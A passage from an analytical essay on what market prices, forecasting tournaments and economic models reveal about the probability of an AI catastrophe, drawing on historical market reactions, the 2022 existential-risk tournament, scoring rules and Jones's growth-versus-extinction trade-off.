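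Austrian bonds gave a little more warning, as investors in the country closest to the danger reacted first. The bonds' yield rose from 4.65% to 4.94% in the week to 17 July. By the end of the year, they had lost 23% of their value and consols had lost 9.3%. Anyone who held British government bonds until 1920 lost 46% after inflation.

Investors knew a major European war would be costly. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, notes that the editors of The Economist thought it obvious that such a war would hit financial markets hard. But crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the previous decade had hardly affected London bond prices. None had led to a general war, so investors who had learned to ignore such crises had been right until 1914.

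Ferguson concludes from calm bond prices before the war that it must have been less probable than historians suggest, because well-connected investors would have seen it coming. This is Cowen's argument applied to 1914, and it has the same weakness. Ferguson also says that nobody at the time could have put a probability on a great war. If so, calm bond prices are poor evidence that it was unlikely.

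Investors were much more alert before the Second World War. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935. In October 1938, The Economist wrote that nearly everyone in the City of London had considered the possibility of a war involving Britain. The Depression also hurt these bonds, so not all of the decline reflects fear of war. Still, Ferguson makes a good case that investors who remembered 1914 were watching for a repeat. He suggests, more tentatively, that such lessons fade after about 25 years.

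Even alert investors may not react in proportion to the danger. France and Poland both faced the end of their sovereignty, yet their main share indices fell by less than 25% from their earlier peaks, according to research by Jedrzej Białkowski and Ehud Ronn.

### The Cuban missile crisis

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He told the public in a televised address on the evening of 22 October and openly mentioned the risk of nuclear war. US shares fell by 2.63% the next day, compared with 6.95% on a single day that May, for reasons that remain unclear. Time magazine reported that speculators also bid gold up to its highest London price of the year and bought sugar, grain and copper futures because they expected shortages. Buying those futures was a bet that people would still need the goods.

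City A.M.'s *The S&P500 says the Cuban missile crisis never happened* reports an argument similar to the one people now make about AI. Lars Christensen, an analyst at Danske Bank, pointed out that the S&P 500 was flat over the 13 days of the crisis and argued that it would have fallen sharply if the world had really been close to catastrophe.

Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, agree that investors seem to have thought a nuclear exchange very unlikely. In their simplest test, they found no significant effect of the crisis on US, Canadian or Mexican shares. When they allowed for changes in volatility, they estimated that the crisis lowered US returns by almost 0.4 percentage points a day. They offer two reasons why the effect wasn't larger. Tension over Cuba had been building for years, so prices may already have reflected some of the danger. Also, investors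 who bet on a market collapse would have profited only if there was a war, which they might not have survived.

In *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, the economist David Finer (2021) looked for signs that investors feared war by comparing companies with headquarters in the ten most populous urban areas with companies based elsewhere. He chose this comparison because government planners and the public both expected Soviet missiles to hit the biggest cities first. On the day after Kennedy's address, shares in the big-city companies fell by 0.73 percentage points more than shares in the others, after adjusting for industry and other common influences on returns. Among the larger half of companies, the gap was 0.99 points. The gap shrank as the crisis eased, and Finer rarely found one as large when he assigned companies to locations at random.

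Investors therefore considered, at least for a day, which companies a nuclear war would destroy. This makes sense only if they expected someone to survive to own the remaining companies. In a 1963 survey, most Americans said the country could recover from a nuclear war.

It is less clear whether investors feared the war enough. Finer used opinion polls and the history of earlier crises to estimate that people would have put the chance of such a crisis ending in nuclear war at about 9%. If the whole 2.63% fall came from a 9-point rise in the perceived chance of war, investors expected war to cost shareholders only about 29% of their wealth. If they expected to lose 90%, they thought the chance of war had risen by only about 3 points. Finer's own model allows for investors' dislike of risk, which makes the small fall even harder to explain. He concludes that investors underreacted, that they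 minded risk less than economists usually assume, or that the polls are a poor guide to what investors believed.

Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. He had better information than investors, though even he didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons. Because the war never happened, nobody can say whether 3% or 30% was closer to the true probability. But the episode shows how weak a market signal can be. The day after the president warned of nuclear war on television, the share index fell as it might on an ordinary bad day.

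### Nuclear fear and saving

The economist Joel Slemrod also used the Cold War to test the theory that people save less when they expect the world to end. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he found that the perceived threat of nuclear war had a large effect on private saving in the United States, though he didn't regard his tests as conclusive. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he tried several measures of the threat, including the Doomsday Clock, which a group of scientists sets to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe.

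His later study, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 20 rich countries in the early 1980s. Private saving rates were lower in countries where more people thought a world war was likely, by 4.1 percentage points for every 10 percentage points more who thought so. Russett and Slemrod found the same pattern among individuals in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. In 1990 telephone surveys, Americans who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving.

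The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues says that the survey of individuals linked fear of war to more saving, but the survey linked it to less. The draft also reports positive correlations over time between US saving and measures of the threat, including the Doomsday Clock. The clock may explain some of the confusion, because the number of minutes to midnight rises as the danger falls.

The link between greater fear of war and lower saving supports their theory. It also suggests that fearful people saw nuclear war mainly as a threat to their lives, since expecting to survive in poverty would have been a reason to save more. But this is only a correlation, and people who fear war may differ from others in ways the surveys missed. The effect in the comparison between countries is also implausibly large. Taken literally, it implies that the private saving rate would fall by 16 percentage points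 if the share of people expecting a world war rose from 10% to 50%.

The effect, if real, appeared in household saving over months and years. Treasury yields barely moved the day after Kennedy's address, so bond traders either expected no such change in saving or didn't think the crisis would last long enough to cause one.

### Mortgages and Covid-19

The clearest warning before the 2008 financial crisis came from an obscure, specialized market. The ABX indices, launched in January 2006, tracked the cost of insuring bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers). The index for some of the lowest-rated bonds lost roughly a third of its value in early 2007, but the index for the top-rated bonds stayed close to full value until that summer, and US shares set a record in October. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and by March 2009 US shares had fallen 57% from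 their peak.

Professional investors modeled the danger correctly but underestimated its probability. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), by Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues, reproduces a 2005 analysis in which Lehman researchers estimated that subprime bonds would lose about 17% if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. That loss would be disastrous for investors who thought the bonds were safe. The researchers called this scenario "meltdown" and gave it a 5% chance.

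The pessimists also needed something to trade. Before 2005, betting against subprime bonds was difficult. After banks created standard contracts for it, a few investors made fortunes, though the fund manager Michael Burry had to stop his clients from withdrawing their money before his bet paid off. No comparable contract exists for an AI catastrophe.

Investors had more warning before the COVID-19 crash in early 2020. China locked down the city of Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 index still rose by about 2% between the lockdown and 19 February, when it set a record. It fell by 34% over the next five weeks.

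As in 1962, the differences between companies were more informative than the index. Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner, in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (2020), found that companies that traded heavily with China did worse than others in the early weeks. Once the virus spread to Europe and the United States, investors turned against companies with a lot of debt and little cash. Investors seem to have treated the virus first as a problem for Chinese supply chains, even though evidence that it could spread more widely was public.

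In August 2020, the S&P 500 reached a new record while the pandemic was killing thousands of people a day. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect companies to earn, and those expectations can recover long before the deaths stop. A catastrophe that kills many people might therefore lower share prices less than a banking crisis does.

### The hydrogen bomb and the Challenger

Markets have also revealed facts that governments and companies were keeping secret or did not yet know. In 1954, Armen Alchian was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He wanted to identify the secret fuel in the new hydrogen bomb, so he looked up the share prices of companies that produced the likely materials. One company's price stood out, and Alchian concluded that the fuel was lithium. RAND had his paper withdrawn and destroyed.

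Joseph Newhard repeated the exercise in *The Stock Market Speaks* (2014). He found that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose by 28% in March 1954, the month in which the United States first tested a bomb with lithium fuel, and by 461% over the year. Presumably some buyers knew about the government's lithium orders or had guessed.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986. Four large companies had built most of the shuttle system, and outsiders had no obvious reason to blame one over another. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin, in *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market* (2003), found that shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell almost 12% that day, while shares in the other three fell about 2% to 3%. More than four months later, a presidential commission confirmed that a seal in one of Thiokol's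 boosters had failed.

This was an impressive result, though a random pick among the four companies would have been right a quarter of the time. We also remember Alchian's inference because it was correct, and nobody has counted the similar guesses that were wrong.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying because cold weather might stop the seals from working. Their warning was private, so investors could not act on it. Thiokol's share price therefore gave no warning before the accident, even though it was a good indicator of the cause afterward.

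### Why investors notice some dangers and miss others

In most of the successes, an event had already happened or a project was already under way, and investors had to work out who would gain or lose from it. They are good at this. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, shares in electricity companies that relied on nuclear power fell much more than shares in other ones. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, share prices reacted significantly in Sweden and the Netherlands, which were closer to the fallout, but not in Italy or the United States. Burdekin and Siklos cite both results.

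Experience helps investors forecast a rare disaster if it resembles the last one, as it did in the 1930s, but investors can relax after a run of false alarms, as they did before 1914. A short horizon also helps, because traders can't easily wait years for a profit. But in early 2020 the danger was only weeks away, and the index still didn't reflect it.

An AI catastrophe has no precedent, its date is uncertain and, in the worst case, nobody would profit from it. Investors have been worst at anticipating this kind of event. They would probably react quickly to a serious accident that they could trace to one AI company, so the high share prices of AI companies are reasonable evidence that investors don't know of such an accident now.

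Disaster followed in five of these cases: the two wars, the 2008 banking collapse, the pandemic and the Challenger accident. A month beforehand, prices were calm in three of the five but already reflected alarm in 1939 and 2008. If prices therefore have roughly a 60% chance of staying calm before a disaster, calm prices lower a 10% probability of disaster to about 6.6%, using the same false-alarm rate as before. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, especially since people remember some of them because they were surprises. But they make it hard to believe that prices would nearly always reflect a coming disaster a month ahead, let alone years ahead.

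The list also leaves out times when investors were calm and the experts who predicted disaster were wrong. In 2008, Ferguson thought investors might be too relaxed about nuclear terrorism. He quoted the political scientist Graham Allison, who thought a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city more likely than not by 2014 if governments didn't change course. Richard Garwin, who helped to design the hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. At that rate, the chance of none in the 18 years since then would be about 2%, so investors who ignored his figure were right to do so. Matthew Bunn's estimate of 29% over ten years is much harder to reject, because it left a 71% chance that nothing would happen.

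### Disasters that leave no record

No market record can include a human extinction, so nobody can count how often prices stayed calm before one. The nearest equivalents are cases in which some investors lost everything while others kept trading. Russia's Bolshevik government, for example, defaulted on its foreign bonds in 1918, and by the 1930s they were almost worthless. A historian who studied only the markets that stayed open would greatly overestimate how safe investing was.

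Some researchers think a similar problem distorts estimates of extinction risk. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called it the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. People can only look back on a history that allowed them to exist, so the worst catastrophes will be missing from their past no matter how common they are.

Let $P$ be the chance that a certain catastrophe happens in some period, and $Q$ the chance that observers survive if it does. Among the histories that still contain observers, the proportion that include the catastrophe is:

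$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If the chance of a catastrophe, $P$, is 50% and the chance that observers survive it, $Q$, is 10%, about 9% of the observers who remain will find one in their past. Observers who took this as the true frequency would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. If nobody can survive the catastrophe, $Q$ is zero and no observer ever finds one in the past.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues instead, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), that the missing histories don't bias the estimate. One way to see his objection is to treat survival as evidence. Suppose one theory puts $P$ at 50% and another puts it at 1%, with $Q$ at 10% in both. The chance that observers exist and find no catastrophe in their past is $1-P$, which is 50% on the first theory and 99% on the second. A clean record therefore favours the safer theory by almost two to one, just as it would without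 selection. The shadow appears only if the observers take their own existence for granted. The chance of a clean record is then 91% on the first theory and 99.9% on the second, so finding one barely helps them choose between the theories.

The disagreement is about whether people can learn anything from the fact that they are alive. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and they all miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but it would still be strange not to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The example favours the critics, at least where the danger threatened people who already existed.

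However, the critics' view gives little reason to think AI is safe. Humanity's long survival is good evidence against frequent extinctions from asteroids or volcanoes because those hazards were present throughout, but for almost all of that time there was no AI that could have killed anyone.

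## What forecasters say and how far their record can be checked

Some forecasters give explicit probabilities of an AI catastrophe, which market prices do not provide. The most elaborate attempt to collect their estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave it 3%. People cite the lower figure as reassurance and the higher one as a warning, but nobody has yet found a way to tell which group is better at this kind of question.

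### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and involved 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers offered prizes for arguments that helped other people to forecast better. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

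| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The 2.1% and 0.38% that The Irish Times reported in 2026 are the superforecasters' answers from this tournament. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures were almost four years old when the newspaper reported them.

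Cowen put AI on a par with nuclear war, and the superforecasters partly agreed. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, while the lowest recorded answer was zero, according to comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The experts also weren't a random sample of their fields. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) quotes the finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists worry about AI more than most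 people. Another reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions also included different examples of unlikely events, which may explain part of the gap. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected by such differences, since most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But nobody repeated the experiment on them, and an effect a thousand times weaker could still change an estimate several hundredfold.

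### Why the two groups did not converge

Few participants in Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' study (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, changed their minds after four months of argument, despite the prospect of prize money. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were about the distant future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon, which could explain stubbornness on both sides. Some participants instead blamed the format, because they had to argue in written comments and often waited more than a week for a reply.

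The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, after which each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The question covered extinction by 2100 and also a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4.

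Despite the gap between these numbers, the two groups agreed about a lot. Both thought there was roughly a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

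An observer could not tell from bond yields which group investors agreed with. The formula used earlier implies that a 3% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 adds about 0.04 percentage points to the real interest rate. The worried group's 20% would add only about 0.3 points, even if all of it were the chance of extinction.

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Researchers who are worried about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and only 17% of those invited had replied to the previous one, in 2022. That same year, 13 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided that no earlier catastrophe prevented it. A takeover need not kill anybody,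 so this figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's, but the different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of experts who repeatedly answer questions about AI. This should make it easier to see how expert opinion changes as AI improves.

### What the first resolved questions showed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal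 level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four questions all depended on how fast language models improved, so a person who misjudged that would have been wrong on all of them. The evidence in favour of the experts is therefore weaker than the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent questions would give.

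Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The typical participant also did worse than two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that current trends would continue. Expecting little change worked well because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but it would be a poor way to predict an abrupt change.

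The institute had hoped to find out whether forecasters' accuracy was related to how much they worried about long-term risks, but the correlations were all close to zero. One commenter on the 2023 announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which had done very well in another forecasting competition, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. This is also weak evidence, because the commenter chose from a handful of forecasters whom a blogger had happened to praise.

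Even if the superforecasters were wrong about the pace of AI, they could still be right about its dangers. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform society as profoundly. The 78 superforecasters who answered had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Assuming such AI arrived by 2070, they raised it to 1%, while the experts who answered went from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who became certain that it was coming might therefore roughly quadruple their estimate and still be far below the experts. Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, which none of the 38 questions tested.

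### How many questions it takes

A good record on ordinary questions can show that someone judges evidence well, but it reveals little about whether they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Suppose two people forecast a series of independent events, each of which really has a 1% chance of happening. One always says 1% and the other always says 0.1%. The logarithmic score gives a forecaster the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to whatever happened. On average, the better forecaster gains this much per question:

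$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014$$

The first term is the large gain on the rare occasions when the event happens, and the second is the small loss when it doesn't. A total gap of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, means that the record favours the better forecaster by 20 to 1. Reaching it takes about 210 questions on average, and the result still depends heavily on luck:

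| Events in 210 questions | Chance of this | What the record favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.1%, by 6.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 26% | 1%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 1%, by 15 to 1 |
| 3 or more | 35% | 1%, by at least 150 to 1 |

If the true rate is 0.1% instead, it takes about 440 questions on average for the results to favour the forecaster who gave that rate by 20 to 1. In this example, exposing exaggerated fears therefore takes about twice as many questions as exposing complacency.

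Nobody has hundreds of independent questions about AI catastrophes on which to check forecasters. The extinction question can resolve only once, and people can only observe the outcome in which humanity survives. If humanity still exists in 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1. If no AI catastrophe of any kind has happened by then, that will favour the superforecasters' 2.13% over the experts' 12% by 1.1 to 1.

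The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give a more extreme example. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never says less than 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better one had the higher score. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors and barely distinguishes small probabilities, each would need on the order of a trillion.

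Much of the difficulty comes from the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions they receive outweighs the difference in skill, and they disagree on only one question in a hundred. If both answered the same questions, telling them apart with the logarithmic score would take only about 100,000 questions, including about 1,000 on risks below 1%. A tournament limited to rare events could require even fewer. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no existing record comes close, but the problem is as much a shortage of suitable questions as a flaw in scoring.

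Even a long record of predicting rare events well might not show that a forecaster can predict what AI will do. Someone could learn to predict rare floods and bank failures by studying past ones, but there are no comparable cases to learn from when predicting what a superhuman AI would do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's success with elections is no reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

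### Why a market on extinction has no useful price

A prediction market on human extinction would not remove the need to choose between forecasters, because traders who think the price is too low have little reason to bet against it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity is extinct by the end of 2100. Nobody could collect, so the contract is worth nothing to a trader who plans to hold it, even one who puts the chance at 50%. Someone might buy it hoping to resell it to a more frightened trader, but that trader would also have to resell it before extinction.

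If traders could correct every mistake for free, the price would therefore be zero whatever they believed. In practice, the long wait for payment can keep it above zero. Suppose the price is 5 cents and a trader is certain that humanity will survive. The trader can take the other side for 95 cents and collect $1 in 74 years, a return of about 0.07% a year. A savings account would pay more, so the trader doesn't make the trade.

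At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar in 74 years is worth about 5.5 cents today. That is the most a trader who is certain of survival should pay for the "no" side, and the "yes" side is worth nothing to anybody. Buyers of the two sides would together put up at most 5.5 cents, but the exchange needs a full dollar to guarantee the payout. If everyone traded only for profit, there would be no trades and no price. The exchange could fix this by paying interest on the stakes, but then the price of "yes" would fall to zero.

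The delay matters even for much shorter contracts. If a contract ends in four years and the exchange pays no interest, someone certain of survival should pay no more than about 85 cents for the "no" side. A quoted extinction probability of up to about 15% could therefore persist because traders would see too little profit in correcting it.

Sites that use play money or points, such as Manifold and Metaculus, remove the financial cost of waiting, but a forecaster who wants only a high score should still put the chance of human extinction at zero, because that earns the best possible score if humanity survives and nobody will be left to score it otherwise. According to Hadshar's 2023 post, Metaculus users put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, so many of them were presumably reporting what they believed rather than maximising their points. They gave 3.99% to an AI failure that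 reduces the population by more than 10%, a question that survivors could still score.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends asking forecasters for probabilities directly instead of setting up a market. It cites evidence that such polls tend to beat markets on questions that take months or years to resolve. Polls also make it easier to identify skilled forecasters and to change how they are rewarded.

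### Scoring forecasters on one another

The tournament's organisers could not pay people in 2100 for being right, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored better the closer these predictions were to those groups' answers, and the organisers could work out the scores within days.

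Asking forecasters to predict another group's estimates relies on the hope that careful people will agree most easily on the truth. If forecasters can't communicate with that group and expect its members to study the question seriously, their best strategy is to study it seriously too. Karger and his co-authors report that in an earlier experiment, predicting other forecasters' estimates often produced forecasts as accurate as predicting the events directly. That experiment included forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, for which participants had plenty of recent data.

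Reciprocal scoring gives people no reward for knowing something that others don't. If a forecaster learns a company secret that raises her own estimate of extinction from 0.4% to 5%, but the people whose forecasts she is predicting don't know it, her best answer is still 0.4%. The method also works badly once everyone has seen the results of an earlier round. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future participants could copy the medians published in 2023 without thinking about AI.

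In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting their colleagues' forecasts were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Nobody knows whether skill at predicting colleagues' forecasts means skill at predicting the distant future, which is what would make this result important. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people. The superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests that this may be because they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

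### Questions about warning signs

Another approach is to ask about events in the next few years that would change people's minds about the distant ones. Karger and colleagues propose arranging these questions in a tree and measuring how useful each one is. Let $A$ be a possible warning sign, $A'$ its absence and $X$ the distant outcome. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their measure is:

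$$\text{Evidence ratio} = \frac{\left|\,\text{mean}\,P(X \mid A) - \text{mean}\,P(X \mid A')\,\right|}{\text{average spread of forecasts within each branch}}$$

A question scores well if its answer would move everyone's forecasts a long way and bring them closer together. In one invented example, forecasters give a 45% chance to global economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the standard deviation of their forecasts is 10 points in both cases, the ratio of the 35-point difference to the standard deviation is 3.5. Learning whether the Red Sox win the World Series wouldn't change the forecast, so that question's ratio is zero.

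Finding good questions has proved difficult. The sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 study spent much of their eight weeks looking for events by 2030 that would bring their views together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer is expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The institute points out that such a small change is partly unavoidable, because people who disagreed mainly about one upcoming event would already be fairly close.

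The answer to a question can be expected to change a forecast only a little, even if one possible answer would change it a lot. In the institute's example, a sceptic puts the long-term risk at 1% and the chance of a certain warning sign at 20%. The sceptic would raise the risk estimate to 3.4% if the sign appeared and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. These questions may therefore be better for alerting people to trouble than for settling arguments.

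The events being forecast also need to be common enough for forecasters to build up a record. Chris Adams, a forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, gets more insight from predicting quantities in the middle of their range than from yes-or-no questions about rare events. For example, forecasters can learn every year from predicting how much companies spend on AI, whether or not anything dramatic happens.

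The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, because they gave it nine times the probability. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%. Either result will be better evidence about how quickly AI develops than about whether it kills people.

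### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past AI extinctions. An astronomer can estimate the risk from a large asteroid by combining physics with thousands of observed small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgment, and estimates in the tournament differed by more than a factor of 100. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

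Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about democracy. They say that a government that restricts what people can do, for example by banning companies from releasing open models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably be expected to accept, and that "Our forecasters feel that the risk is 10%" is not such a justification. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using it for their own decisions.

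They also think the published estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This explanation is plausible, but it fits the experts better than the superforecasters, who gave low estimates and underestimated AI's progress.

Another of their reasons is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says zero and turns out to be wrong receives an infinite penalty, so they argue that an uncertain forecaster should choose a number near the top of their range. But suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 1%. The answer with the best expected score is the average, about 0.5%. That is close to the top of the range measured in factors of ten, but it doesn't exaggerate the risk, because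 it is the chance of the event given what the forecaster knows.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, noted that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect restrictions on AI to increase the risk of extinction. They can hardly know this without some idea of the risk with and without the restrictions. Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

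Hickman's main example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. While newspapers were publishing contradictory predictions, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before Russia invaded. The forecasters responded sensibly to news, but wars between neighbours are common enough to give them a rough starting point, and the outcome was known within months.

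Another example in the same post shows that numbers can also expose contradictory beliefs. Hickman imagines someone who puts extinction risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs contradict each other because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate. If the same person had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "worrying", nobody could have noticed the mistake.

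Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to anyone who treats 0.38% or 3% as a measurement, and equally to anyone who uses the superforecasters' low figure as proof of safety. But some decisions may not depend on which figure is right. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 between efforts to prevent different existential risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave the largest share to AI.

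## What the published research contains and what its gaps show

Cowen complained in 2023 that AI pessimists had no model and very little confirmed research. Economists have since published formal models of extinction risk from AI in peer-reviewed journals, but his complaint about confirmed research still holds. The peer-reviewed literature on AI catastrophe is small, and nothing in it measures how likely a catastrophe is.

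Cowen may already have known of one model. The Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted mentions a recent study in which a Stanford economist weighed AI's dangers against its benefits for productivity. The study was almost certainly a working paper by Charles Jones from the same month.

### Trading growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, a society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction $g$ and carries a chance $h$ of killing everyone. The society should keep going as long as:

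$$h \times v(c) < g$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so $v$ is roughly 6 today.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year. If the annual hazard is 1%, the expected loss of life is worth 6% of consumption, so using the AI is worthwhile. If the hazard is 2%, the loss is worth 12%, and the society should never switch the AI on. Using the AI stops being worthwhile at a hazard of about 1.7%.

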